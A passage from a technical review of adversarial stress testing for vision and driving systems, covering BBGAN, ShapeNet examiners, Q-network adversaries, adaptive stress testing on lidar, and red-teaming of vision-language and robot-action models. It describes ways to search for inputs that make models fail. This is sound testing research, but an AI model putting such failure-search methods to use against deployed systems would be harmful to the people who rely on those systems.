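The density of the tests explains much of this, because a regression that relies on nearby scores has little information where tests are sparse. A thousand tests in three dimensions are as dense as a grid with ten values per parameter, so every new setting has close neighbours with known scores. In ten dimensions, a thousand tests are only as dense as a grid with two values per parameter. Even the detector's 20,000 tests, spread over eight parameters, are only as dense as a grid with between three and four values per parameter.

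The drone tests are the best evidence that the number of parameters matters, because the drone, the simulator and the size of the pool stay the same while the number of anchors changes. Without boosting, BBGAN scored lower than Gaussian process regression on three-anchor tracks (42 percent to 74), the same on four-anchor tracks (94 percent) and higher on five-anchor tracks (86 percent to 44). With boosting, it led on all three and scored 92 percent on five-anchor tracks.

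These figures come from small samples. Hamdi and colleagues give the number of tests per method as 100 in one place and 50 in another. Even with 50 tests, the 42-point gap on the five-anchor tracks is much too large to be chance, but a difference between 98 and 100 percent is not meaningful. They report only one rate for each method and task, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

Boosting also gives BBGAN extra tests of the agent, which the regression methods did not receive. A fairer comparison would test the scenes each regression proposes and refit it to the results, which is roughly how Bayesian optimisation works. The missing entries for Bayesian optimisation therefore weaken the comparison, particularly on the five-anchor tracks. The fooling rate also does not measure variety, and BBGAN's scenes varied much less than those of most other methods. The results support only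 the conclusion that, with many parameters and a limited pool of tests, the generator produces failing scenes more reliably than these versions of the simpler methods.

### Tests on a single 3D model

To remove the effect of changing shapes, Hamdi and colleagues ran a second series with one 3D model at a time. They compared simple, uniformly coloured models with detailed, textured ones. In one set of tests, the adversary controlled only the angles of the camera and the light. In the other, it controlled the camera's angles and the position of a pole that hid 15 percent of the image. The table gives the fooling rates in percent.

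| 3D model | Camera and light: random | Camera and light: BBGAN | Camera and pole: random | Camera and pole: BBGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 70.4 | 96.4 | 58.0 | 96.8 |
| Detailed car | 26.0 | 88.8 | 32.4 | 94.8 |
| Simple motorbike | 53.2 | 92.0 | 52.0 | 95.6 |
| Detailed motorbike A | 10.4 | 90.8 | 37.2 | 99.2 |
| Detailed motorbike B | 13.2 | 16.8 | 39.6 | 100.0 |

With the shape held constant, BBGAN usually fooled the detector in roughly 90 percent of scenes or more. The gain over random views was largest for motorbike A, which the detector missed in only 10.4 percent of them.

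The exception is motorbike B, for which only 16.8 percent of the views BBGAN generated caused a miss, barely more than with random sampling. BBGAN had learned from views in which the detector missed this same motorbike, so a change of shape can't explain the low rate, and the generator must have learned its training examples badly. Poor learning may also explain BBGAN's low rate for aeroplanes before boosting.

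YOLOv3 missed the simple car in 70.4 percent of random views but the detailed one in 26 percent. Much of the 46 percent failure rate under random sampling in the 12-class results may therefore come from crude object models, so that rate does not reliably show how often the detector misses real objects.

### Later tests on newer detectors

All three agents date from 2018, so the fooling rates were measured on systems that are now old. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, left a YOLOv3 variant out of their comparison because its performance no longer represents current detectors. They tested five newer detectors, including YOLOv9 and RT-DETR, on a stop sign in CARLA and on recordings from a real test vehicle. Dim light, such as in fog or when the sun is low, hurt their performance most.

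Vassilev and colleagues' criterion also accounts for stopping distance, which a fixed confidence threshold of 0.3 doesn't. The detectors have to recognise the sign, with sufficient average confidence, while the car still has room to stop. By their formula, a car at 48 kilometres per hour with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 on wet. A detection at 40 metres is therefore early enough on the dry road but too late on the wet one.

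*AegisBench* (2026) tested three recent detectors of different designs, including YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, on aerial search-and-rescue images with simulated low light. At the third level of severity, all three missed every person in two collections, one with 337 people and the other with 1,097. Performance can also depend on the type of scene. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) produced 5,453 artificial aerial images with varied scenery, seasons and weather. YOLOv8 and two other detectors repeatedly did worst at finding vehicles in urban and industrial areas.

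These three studies varied a few conditions in a fixed pattern or sampled them evenly, without training an adversary. This is enough when there are few conditions and failures are common. In such cases, as in the driving test with three parameters, a generative network can improve little on these methods. The studies confirm that current detectors still have systematic weaknesses, but they don't show how BBGAN would perform against those detectors.

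### Later tests on newer driving policies

Hamdi and colleagues found that their driving policy was very sensitive to the camera's height and pitch, and several newer policies have the same weakness. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, 2026) compared planners on recorded drives, with the images recomputed as if the camera had moved. Raising the camera by one metre increased the collision rate of the planner DiffusionDrive from 0.08 to 0.81 percent. For VR-Drive, which had trained on many viewpoints, the rate rose only from 0.06 to 0.11 percent. These tests are open-loop, meaning that the software checks the planned path against the recording and the planner never drives, so its errors can't build up.

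Closed-loop tests in CARLA show much larger effects. In *AppleVLM* (2026), the driving policy TransFuser completed an average of 74 percent of the route with the front camera in its original position, 27.2 percent with the camera tilted by 30 degrees, and 15.2 percent with it moved back by half a metre. The AppleVLM policy lost only 4.1 points from the tilt and 11.5 from the move. In both studies, the researchers chose a handful of camera positions in advance, so a search might find smaller changes that do as much damage.

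Some researchers do search for failures in newer driving systems. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) connects 12 systems to CARLA and uses evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters the most promising tests and keeps the best results. The tests can vary the weather, the traffic lights and the paths of other vehicles and pedestrians. In one test, a driving system based on a vision-language model stood still for a long time because it mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. The paper presents individual cases like this one but has not yet compared failure rates across the systems. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) optimises its tests against a camera-based planner by changing how other road users move.

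### Newer adversaries of the same kind

The closest successor to BBGAN is WOGAN, which also trains a generative adversarial network to produce failing tests. *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems* (Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres, 2022) uses it to generate roads on which a lane-keeping system leaves its lane. WOGAN starts without a finished pool of tests and alternates between running tests and retraining the generator, so earlier results guide later proposals. Its target is also more precise than BBGAN's. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2024) defines the target as the uniform distribution over all failing tests, which rules out a generator that repeats a single failure.

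WOGAN was among the top tools in the 2022 and 2023 competitions between test generators, and in 2024 it ranked first at finding failures in drone flights. Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022) report in *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition* that the organisers ran that year's entries against the driver built into the BeamNG.tech simulator and against DAVE-2, a neural network that steers from camera images. However, the organisers judged the tests that WOGAN ran during training, so the rankings don't measure the finished generator. The driving task varied the shape of the road, according to Peltomäki and Porres, so it is more like the drone-racing test than the tests of camera position and lighting.

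Researchers have also applied searches over lighting and camera position to current robot policies. These are often vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot arm's movements. *Eva-VLA* (2025) tested four such models, which failed in 4 to 23.5 percent of tasks under normal conditions. When an optimiser chose the objects' positions, two of the models, OpenVLA and UniVLA, failed at nearly all the longer tasks. Optimised lighting also caused many more failures in almost every model.

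*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) searches over object positions, background, lighting and camera position together. It rewards a new scene for causing a higher failure rate than earlier scenes to which the policy responds similarly, so repeating a known failure brings little reward. It also targets scenes near the limit of the policy's ability, where the task is still possible. BBGAN's drone test had no such safeguard against tracks that no drone could fly.

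## Image recognition tests that choose the next input from past answers

The "adversarial examiner" that Shu and colleagues built shows an image classifier one view of a 3D object, records the classifier's confidence in the correct class, and uses that number to choose another view. A classifier gives one label for the whole image and, unlike a detector, doesn't locate anything in it. BBGAN runs its whole pool of random tests before its generator learns anything, so the results in that pool don't affect which of its tests are run next.

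### Scoring a classifier by its worst views

The usual evaluation averages a loss, L, which is higher the worse the answer. Let z stand for an object, s for the viewing conditions, g(z, s) for the image that the renderer makes from them, f for the classifier and y(z) for the correct class. The ordinary score is then

E = average over z and s of L(f(g(z, s)), y(z))

and the examiner's score is

E_examiner = average over z of [max over s of L(f(g(z, s)), y(z))]

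Suppose a classifier sees a mug and a lamp in three views each. Its confidence in the correct class is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for the mug and 0.8 in every view of the lamp. Its average confidence is 0.75 across all six views, but 0.55 across each object's worst view.

The examiner's formula still averages over objects, so one object that the classifier always gets wrong can't decide the result. Each object's score, though, depends only on its worst view, and therefore measures how badly the classifier can fail but not how often. A classifier that misses the mug from one exact angle gets the same score as one that misses it from half of all angles, if their lowest confidence is the same.

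Nobody can try every view, so the examiner approximates the maximum loss with a limited number of tests per object. Shu and colleagues' procedure uses the loss from the last test, not the highest loss found. The score can therefore understate a weakness but can't exaggerate it, since no single test's loss can exceed the true maximum. The score also depends on whether the search has settled on high-loss views by the time it stops.

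### Two ways to choose the next view

Both versions of the examiner control nine settings: the brightness of the sun; the brightness, distance and two position angles of a point light; and the distance, two position angles and rotation of the camera. The sun's direction is random but stays the same throughout.

One version uses a recurrent neural network, which produces a sequence one item at a time while carrying information from the earlier items forward. The network assigns a probability to each of the 100 values of the first setting, draws one, and takes it as an input when it chooses the second. The probability of a complete scene is the product of these steps:

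P(s) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(s₉ | s₁, …, s₈)

Because each choice depends on the earlier ones, the network can learn, for example, that a low camera is a problem only in dim light, which nine separate distributions could not express.

The network trains by policy gradient, with the loss as its reward. Shu and colleagues set the loss to minus the probability of the correct class, so the reward runs from −1, when the classifier is certain and right, to 0, when it gives the correct class no probability. Their formula, as written, subtracts no reference value from the reward, so a complete failure leaves the network's weights unchanged, and a test that the classifier passes makes the network less likely to choose that scene again. Averaged over many tests, these updates still move the network in the right direction, but they are noisy early in training.

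The other version is Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process, which predicts the loss at every untested setting along with the uncertainty of the prediction. The next test is the setting with the highest upper confidence bound:

predicted loss + κ × uncertainty

The constant κ determines how much the search favours unexplored settings over those that already look bad. Hamdi and colleagues' Bayesian search picked tests by expected improvement instead. The Gaussian process starts from two random tests and works with continuous ranges. It needs more computation with every test it adds, whereas each step of the recurrent network takes the same amount.

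Both versions start from scratch for each object, so nothing the examiner learns about one lamp carries over to the next.

### Results on ShapeNet

Shu and colleagues tested two classifiers, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet34, on ShapeNet, a collection of 51,190 3D models in 55 classes. They trained both on images rendered from ten random views of each object. The table shows the average probability of the correct class, in percent, after a given number of steps.

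| Classifier | Examiner | Start | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Recurrent network | 63.98 | 65.91 | 18.92 | 2.27 |
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimisation | 60.05 | 43.58 | 29.98 | 25.43 |
| ResNet34 | Recurrent network | 69.03 | 68.58 | 38.86 | 13.13 |
| ResNet34 | Bayesian optimisation | 64.19 | 54.89 | 48.07 | 45.55 |

Bayesian optimisation improves faster at first because each test updates its model's predictions for nearby inputs too. The recurrent network has made no progress after 100 steps but is well ahead by step 300. Shu and colleagues attribute its later lead to an increasing focus on the weaknesses it has already found.

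Scoring each method on its last test probably widens the gap. By the end, the recurrent network draws scenes from a distribution concentrated on failures, so its last scene usually produces one. The Bayesian version may still use its last test on a setting whose result is uncertain, even if an earlier setting produced a much worse result. The recurrent network may also need far more images. Shu and colleagues update it on batches of 32 tests. If every step uses a full batch, 500 steps require 16,000 images per object, compared with about 500 for the Bayesian version.

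The formula requires a random sample, but Shu and colleagues examined only the object in each class that the classifier recognised with the highest confidence. Neither the starting nor the final percentages therefore describe ShapeNet as a whole. The fall still shows that even these objects have views in which the classifier gives the correct class almost no probability.

Some of those views may be unfair tests. Barrels and bowls were among the weakest classes, and Shu and colleagues point out that both look like plain round shapes from below. A person might confuse them too, but the paper reports no test with people. Aeroplanes were easier to recognise because they have distinctive features from every side, which could also help explain why BBGAN had its lowest fooling rate on them.

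A low final score could come from one bad view that the network proposes repeatedly. To check for broader patterns, Shu and colleagues plotted the last 50 scenes for a cap and found clusters of errors that shared a viewpoint or a type of lighting. Two recurrent networks that chose the settings in different orders also converged on the same weaknesses in recognizing a lamp, and an examiner found two blind spots that the researchers had deliberately created through the training data.

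They also trained ResNet34 on fewer views of each object. After 200 steps of the recurrent examiner, the probability of the correct class was 63.8 percent with ten training views per object and 18.9 percent with one. Shu and colleagues conclude that varied training data makes a classifier more robust. But a classifier trained on a tenth of the data would also do worse on random views, and without the starting probabilities it is unclear how much of the difference the examiner uncovered.

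### One adversary for a whole image collection

An examiner that restarts for each object can't learn that darkness, for example, makes objects in general harder to recognise. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, trained a single adversary on images from the whole of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The adversary receives a photograph and chooses how much to rotate it, darken it and change its colour saturation. Each change has five levels, giving 125 combinations.

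The adversary is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each available action. The Q refers to this estimate, not to the episode score. The adversary either takes the action with the highest estimate or picks one at random to explore. Sagar and colleagues lowered the share of random choices from 100 to 60 percent during training, so the search remained broad until the end.

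The reward depends on c, the classifier's confidence in the label it chose:

- K × ln(c / (1 − c + a small constant)) if the label is wrong
- −1 if the label is right

The adversary's reward for an error is about 2.2K when the classifier is 90 percent confident, zero at 50 percent, and −1.4K at 20 percent. If K is 1, any error below about 27 percent confidence is worse for the adversary than a correct answer. The search therefore steers away from images on which the classifier is wrong but unsure. This makes sense if another part of the system can catch unsure answers, but it leaves a large class of mistakes unexplored.

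Sagar and colleagues use two kinds of search. In the wide search, the adversary can jump to any of the 125 combinations. In the local search, it starts from a chosen combination and changes it in small steps. It loses 5 points per step, so it looks for the shortest route to a failure. On ResNet50, that route mostly involved heavy darkening with little rotation or change in saturation.

Sagar and colleagues also mapped the failures of a classifier trained to resist pixel attacks. It withstood small changes better than before but still failed under a combination of strong rotation, darkening and saturation.

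### How many failures the Q-network found

The paper compares the Q-network with random search and with simple rules that return to image classes where failures have already occurred. The Q-network found 499 failures of AlexNet, 153 of ResNet50 and 109 of EfficientNetV2. Each of the simpler methods found at most 44, 22 and 22, respectively.

Sagar and colleagues don't report how many tests produced these counts, so the counts are weak evidence of a tenfold advantage. They are also hard to reconcile with the classifiers' ordinary error rates. AlexNet labels 56.5 percent of ImageNet's photographs correctly, so it should fail on about 435 of every 1,000 even without any changes. Random search found only 33 failures for AlexNet, and 22 and 13 for the other two classifiers. Those counts are close to the 43, 19 and 14 errors expected in just 100 ordinary photographs. If the simpler methods ran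 100 tests and the Q-network ran 1,000, the Q-network's failure rate would be higher only for AlexNet. Sagar and colleagues timed all the methods over 1,000 steps, which suggests equal numbers of tests, but then the low counts need another explanation, such as a stricter definition of failure.

Testing all 125 combinations would have been a more demanding comparison. On 100 photographs, that takes 12,500 classifications, or a little over five minutes for ResNet50 at the speed the paper reports. A learned search becomes useful when there are too many combinations to test them all. Sagar and colleagues ran theirs with up to 15,625 combinations and found that the computing time did not grow exponentially. In their larger searches, Bayesian optimisation tended to get stuck near one failure, as it may also have done on ShapeNet.

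The Q-network's failures had lower entropy, meaning that they were more concentrated. The paper reports this as an advantage, on the grounds that a sharp peak indicates a confident discovery. But concentrated failures may also mean that the search missed other kinds, which is a problem for a tester who wants to find every kind of failure.

### Choosing which failures to repair

The adversary has no information about which failures matter in practice. Sagar and colleagues give the example of a car's detector that fails equally in snow and rain. If the car will drive in a tropical city, only the failures in rain are worth fixing. They therefore plot the combinations in a 3D chart, where colour shows how strongly each one leads to failure and size shows how consistent the result is. A person clicks on points to see sample images and selects the failures to repair, usually giving one to four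 pieces of feedback in total.

Sagar and colleagues repair the classifier by retraining only its last layer at a low learning rate, so that its behaviour elsewhere changes as little as possible. When they run the adversary again, their graphs show fewer failures in all three classifiers, though without exact counts. The drop is smallest for EfficientNetV2, the most accurate of the three. The repaired combination is no longer EfficientNetV2's main weakness. New peaks, lower than the old ones, appear at other combinations, and the engineer can repeat the process if any of them matter.

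AlexNet benefited least from the repair, and the adversary's total reward rose afterward. Sagar and colleagues attribute this to AlexNet's low accuracy, because it fails in so many places that fixing one has little effect. The reward also grows with the classifier's confidence, so fewer but more confident errors could also have raised the total. *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024) later applied the method to an image generator, with a language model writing the prompts and assigning the rewards.

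### Choosing images for vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text, such as a question, and answers in words. In *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024), Ruan, Liu and colleagues started from a single photograph and searched for object positions that confuse such models. Their software cuts out the main object, rebuilds it in 3D, moves it and blends it back into the background. Six numbers describe the movement: three rotations, two shifts and a change of size.

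An evolutionary search maintains a bell-shaped distribution over these numbers. In each round it draws a batch of positions, scores the resulting images, and moves the distribution towards the best ones. An image scores well if it looks natural and the model's image and text encoders assign a low probability to the correct label. Ruan and colleagues trained a separate network on 120,000 scored images to judge naturalness. Without it, the search drifted towards distorted objects, and failures on those do not show that a model is weak to changes in viewpoint.

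On the images that the search produced, two older models, OpenCLIP and BLIP-2, lost 65 to 80 percent of their recognition performance. GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, lost nearly half its performance in describing images and answering questions about them. The search needs only a model's two encoders, but OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's, so the images it failed on were chosen to make another model fail. The search describes bad positions with a bell curve, which has a single peak, so it can describe only one range of them per photograph, even if there are several.

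The evolutionary search can vary only the six numbers it starts with. A language model can also propose conditions that nobody listed in advance. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tools to generate images, edit them and run a vision model on them. The resulting agent looks for features that the vision model wrongly depends on:

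1. It proposes a feature, such as a classroom background for pictures of teachers.
2. It generates or edits images to test the idea and revises it until it reaches a conclusion.
3. It generates new images with and without the feature and predicts which will score high.
4. If the scores don't match the predictions, it starts again with the new evidence, for up to ten rounds.

The agent found that a YOLOv8 detector trained for driving relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and detects cyclists best from behind or at 45 degrees. Such findings predict how the detector will behave in untested scenes, which a list of failing images does not.

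To measure how often the agent is right, Li and colleagues built 130 models, each with a known dependence. The agent's conclusions predicted the models' behaviour better with each round, and better than those of an earlier agent that skipped the final check. They then built ten models with two dependences each. The agent identified both in four out of five cases when a model needed both features at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach, but in only one out of five when either feature was enough. Li and colleagues think the agent stops as soon as one explanation works. It also did worse on dependences that contradict common associations, possibly because biases in the language model affect which ideas the agent tries.

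### Choosing questions about fixed images

Much of the newer work keeps the images unchanged and trains an adversary to generate difficult questions about them. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes. One vision-language model generates questions about the photographs, a frozen one answers them, and a third checks whether each question is valid and each answer is correct. The question generator receives a reward when a valid question gets a wrong answer. The reward is smaller if the question resembles an earlier successful one or begins with the same words as many others.

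Training the adversary raised the share of valid questions that the answering model got wrong from 32.2 to 47.6 percent. When Jain and colleagues removed the rewards for variety, the share rose to 66.7 percent, but the questions collapsed into a few templates such as "How many...". These questions covered 108 skills instead of 126, so they revealed the least about the model despite fooling it most often.

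The failure rate also depends on the adversary's strength. Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 29.4 percent of questions from an adversary with 3 billion parameters and 39.0 percent of questions from one with 7 billion. For questions about traffic signs, the rate rose from 40.7 to 59.0 percent. These figures come from an automatic judge that agreed with people on only 75 percent of sampled answers.

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingRL*, trained their questioner on pairs of questions about the same image and topic, teaching it to prefer the one that produced a wrong answer. After four rounds, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 86.6 to 65.5 percent. The model often miscounted groups of more than five objects and tended to answer "yes" too readily. The questions also worked on models other than the target. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 73.8 percent correctly. GPT-4o, which had helped judge the target's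 answers during training, answered 83.9 percent correctly. People answered all of them correctly. After the fourth round, the questioner kept improving against its target but not against the other models, so Xu and colleagues stopped there.

In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), a language model acts much like the interviewer in Shu and colleagues' comparison. It asks about one object in an image, follows up on the same object to check whether the answers stay consistent, and asks about plausible objects that aren't in the picture.

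### Checking that the right answer has not changed

*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) describes a search that alters images and rewords questions, which can change the correct answer. A separate vision-language model therefore checks whether the original answer is still correct, without access to the tested model's output, before judging that output. It confirmed 81.7 percent of the apparent failures, so nearly one in five would have been wrongly counted as failures without this check. Human reviewers agreed with 89 to 95 percent of a sample of the confirmed failures.

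Duan and colleagues also looked for failures that occur only when the image and the question change together. They first tested each change separately, then combined changes that the model had handled correctly on their own. On Qwen3-VL, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, they found 112 to 250 confirmed joint failures per 1,000 combined tests. A search that varied only the image would have missed all of them. Most of these failures probably occur because the effects of the two changes add up, rather than because the changes interact in some special way. For the models whose output scores were available, the sum of the two separate effects predicted 83.5 percent of the joint failures.

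## Searching for likely sequences of disturbances in lidar perception

A car's perception system combines many sensor readings a second, unlike an image classifier, which processes one picture at a time. A single bad reading may do no harm, but a few small errors in the right order can make the system lose track of a vehicle. Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for such sequences with an adversary that disturbs the agent under test at every time step. The adversary receives a higher reward when the disturbances that lead to a failure are more probable, so AST needs a disturbance model that gives the probability of every disturbance the adversary can choose.

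### Origin in aircraft collision avoidance

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced AST and used it to test a prototype of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not yet following an instruction, and a model fitted to radar recordings of American airspace gave the probability of each manoeuvre. The search found failures in 18 percent of the two-aircraft encounters and 25 percent of the three-aircraft ones. In the rest, a failure may have been impossible or the search may have missed it.

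Like Corso, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), a longer account of the method, argues for looking for probable failures because an adversary can almost always force a failure of some kind. Probabilities help an engineer decide which failures to study first. In one three-aircraft encounter, ACAS X told every aircraft to climb at the same rate, so they never separated. In another, one aircraft was trapped between two others. The model gave the first encounter a probability density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ and the second 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶. These numbers are useful only for comparison, but they clearly show that the first problem, which the developers already knew about, should be studied first.

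*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied AST to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The adversary set each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. In one of three scenarios, the car was at fault because it ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road. In the other two, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and the engineers had nothing to fix after the collision. Koren and colleagues conclude that only collisions the car is responsible for should count, so failure must still be defined carefully even when the search uses a probability model.

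The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) lists uses of the method in flight management and language models, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it for maritime systems.

### The reward

At each time step t, the adversary chooses a disturbance x_t, to which the disturbance model gives the probability p(x_t). The adversary's reward is

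- 0 when the agent fails, which ends the episode
- log p(x_t) at every step before that
- −α, a large penalty, if the episode ends without a failure

If the disturbances are independent, the probability of the whole sequence is the product p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T). Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so the reward uses the logarithm of each probability. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product, which increases as the product increases. The failing sequence with the highest total reward is therefore also the most probable one.

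Suppose two sequences of three disturbances both cause a crash. In the first, each disturbance has a probability of 0.5. In the second, two have a probability of 0.9 and one has a probability of 0.05. Their total rewards are −2.08 and −3.21, and their probabilities are 0.125 and 0.041. The adversary chooses the first sequence because, relative to it, the improbable disturbance in the second lowers the total reward more than the two probable ones raise it.

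The penalty α has to be large enough that the adversary doesn't choose a probable sequence that doesn't lead to a failure. It was infinite in Lee and colleagues' original formula, but in their experiments they used a penalty that grows with the miss distance.

The choice of penalty also affects how probable the failures are. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried several penalty values on the planning software of a self-driving truck. With α at 1,000, 72 percent of the adversary's episodes ended in a collision, and their average log-probability was −2,124. With α at 10,000, the collision rate rose to 96 percent, but the average log-probability fell to −5,360. The figures are noisy because each setting had only 300 training episodes, and the collision rate at an α of 5,000 was only 55 percent.

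The log-probabilities steer the search away from implausible failures only if the search can find more plausible ones. If only absurd disturbances make the agent fail, the adversary will still propose the least absurd one it can find. A tester therefore has to check how probable the result is as well as whether the agent failed.

### Driving the estimate to failure

In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), Delecki, Itkina and colleagues adapted AST to perception. In the earlier tests, the adversary made aircraft or cars come too close to each other. Here, every vehicle moves exactly as it did in a recording, and the adversary disturbs the sensor data until the system's estimate of the scene is badly wrong. The estimate doesn't control a car, so the test cannot show whether the error would have caused a crash.

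The recordings come from nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second driving scenes with the true position of each vehicle marked. Delecki and colleagues used the lidar data, which consists of clouds of 3D points where laser pulses hit a surface, scanned 20 times a second. Three programs process the points in turn:

1. PointPillars, the detector, puts a 3D box with a position and heading around each vehicle in a scan.
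2. AB3DMOT, the tracker, links the boxes from successive scans into one track per vehicle. It uses a Kalman filter, which combines the position expected from earlier scans with the newly detected one.
3. CoverNet, the trajectory predictor, rates a fixed set of possible paths for each vehicle that isn't parked.

A small error in one program can cause a larger one in the next. If the detector draws a vehicle's box facing the wrong way, the predictor can then predict that the vehicle will drive in the opposite direction.

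Delecki and colleagues generated the disturbances with LISA, a program that simulates how rain affects lidar. It removes some points, adds errors to measured distances and creates false points where raindrops reflect the laser. It takes a rain rate in millimetres per hour and draws the effects at random from physics-based distributions.

### Tree search over random seeds

A scan contains far too many points for an adversary to choose the rain's effect on each one, so Delecki and colleagues' adversary chooses a random seed at each time step. A seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same rain, so the list of seeds fully determines a test.

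The adversary looks for a good list with Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go. Each branch of the tree is a seed, and each path from the root is the beginning of a test. One round of the search works as follows:

1. Starting from the root, the search follows known seeds or occasionally adds a new one, until it reaches a sequence that isn't in the tree.
2. It adds that sequence to the tree.
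3. It completes the scene with randomly drawn seeds.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average for every seed on the path.

Among the seeds it already knows at a given point, the search follows the one with the highest value of

average reward + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the search has tried that seed there, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds with few trials, so the search doesn't commit too early to one that happened to do well. Another rule limits how many seeds it tries at each point. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used for ACAS X, 100 visits to a point allow about 25 different seeds. Without this limit, the search would hardly ever try the same seed twice, and its averages would mean little.

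Seeds make the method easy to apply to a black box. Even if the search can't access the tracker's memory of earlier scans, it can return to any earlier point by restarting the scene and replaying the seeds. But similar seeds don't produce similar rain, so a success with seed 41 doesn't help predict the result of seed 42.

In the crosswalk tests, Koren and colleagues compared tree search with a neural network that chooses the disturbances directly. In the first scenario, the network needed 800,000 simulation steps, compared with 491 million for tree search, and found a more probable collision. They report that the network needed less than 1 percent as many steps, but this holds for only two of the three scenarios. In the other, tree search needed 1.85 million steps, even after the paper multiplied the average of its runs by 100 for greater confidence. The network's collisions were more probable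 partly because it could set the sensor noise to almost zero when noise wasn't needed, whereas the seeds used in tree search always add a little noise to every measurement.

### Fifteen lost points

Delecki and colleagues first tested the method on one vehicle with a simpler disturbance than rain. Each lidar point on the vehicle had a 10 percent chance of disappearing, independently of the others. If n of m points disappear, the probability of that exact outcome is

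p = 0.1ⁿ × 0.9^(m − n)

Each additional lost point replaces a factor of 0.9 with 0.1, which divides the probability by nine. The most probable failure is therefore the one with the fewest lost points.

The vehicle was turning left and passing partly out of view. The adversary at first removed points at every time step but gradually learned to remove fewer. In its final sequence, it removed no points until the third step, then removed 15 from the vehicle's front. The detector's estimate of the vehicle's heading was off by almost 180 degrees, and the predictor forecast that the vehicle would drive the wrong way.

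For comparison, Delecki and colleagues used Iterative Salience Occlusion, an attack that works on one scan at a time. It uses the detector's inner workings to find the points that contribute most to a detection, then removes them until the detector fails. It removed 112 points, and the detector never found the vehicle. If both sequences cover the same scans, the 97 additional points make the attack's sequence more than 10⁹² times less probable. But the attack was not designed to find probable failures, and it stops as soon as the detector fails, so it doesn't look for errors that appear only later in the pipeline.

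The most probable failure also differs from a typical one. Under this model, a vehicle with 100 points would usually lose about ten of them in every scan, and the chance of losing none in a scan is only about 1 in 38,000. The 15 missing points show how little disturbance is enough to cause a failure, but a failure that occurred by chance would probably have many more points missing across the sequence.

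### Results in simulated rain

Delecki and colleagues then ran the search on 123 nuScenes scenes recorded in clear weather. They compared it with random search, which tried the same number of rain sequences (up to 2,000 per scene) and kept the most probable failure.

| Method | Rain (mm per hour) | Failures counted | Scenes with a failure | Average observations of the vehicle before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
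| Random search | 20–40 | Tracking and prediction | 25.1% | 12.2 |
| AST | 20–40 | Tracking and prediction | 51.2% | 7.5 |
| Random search | 5–15 | Tracking and prediction | 22.1% | 13.9 |
| AST | 5–15 | Tracking and prediction | 31.7% | 8.6 |
| Random search | 5–15 | Prediction only | 21.9% | 16.5 |
| AST | 5–15 | Prediction only | 29.3% | 9.5 |
| Scan-by-scan attack | None | Tracking and prediction | 69.1% | 5.8 |

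In heavy rain, AST found failures in about 63 scenes, twice as many as random search. In lighter rain, it led by only about 12 scenes, and for prediction failures by about nine. AST also took 90 minutes per scene compared with 60 for random search, which could have tried 50% more sequences in the same time. AST is clearly better in heavy rain, but the evidence for lighter rain is weaker. These results don't measure how often perception fails in rain, because a scene counts as a failure if just one of up to 2,000 sequences caused one.

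The scan-by-scan attack found failures in the most scenes, but it removed 8.1 percent of the points on the affected vehicle. The table gives 0.04 percent for AST in heavy rain, which is a fifth of a point even on a vehicle with 500 points. Either most failures in rain came from false points and wrong distances, or the table mixes percentages with fractions and the true figure is about 4 percent. In both cases, AST removed less of the vehicle than the attack did. Over the whole scan, however, AST moved or removed 4.1 percent of the points and the attack only 0.11 percent, because rain affects everything around the car. The claim that AST needs smaller disturbances therefore holds only for the vehicle itself.

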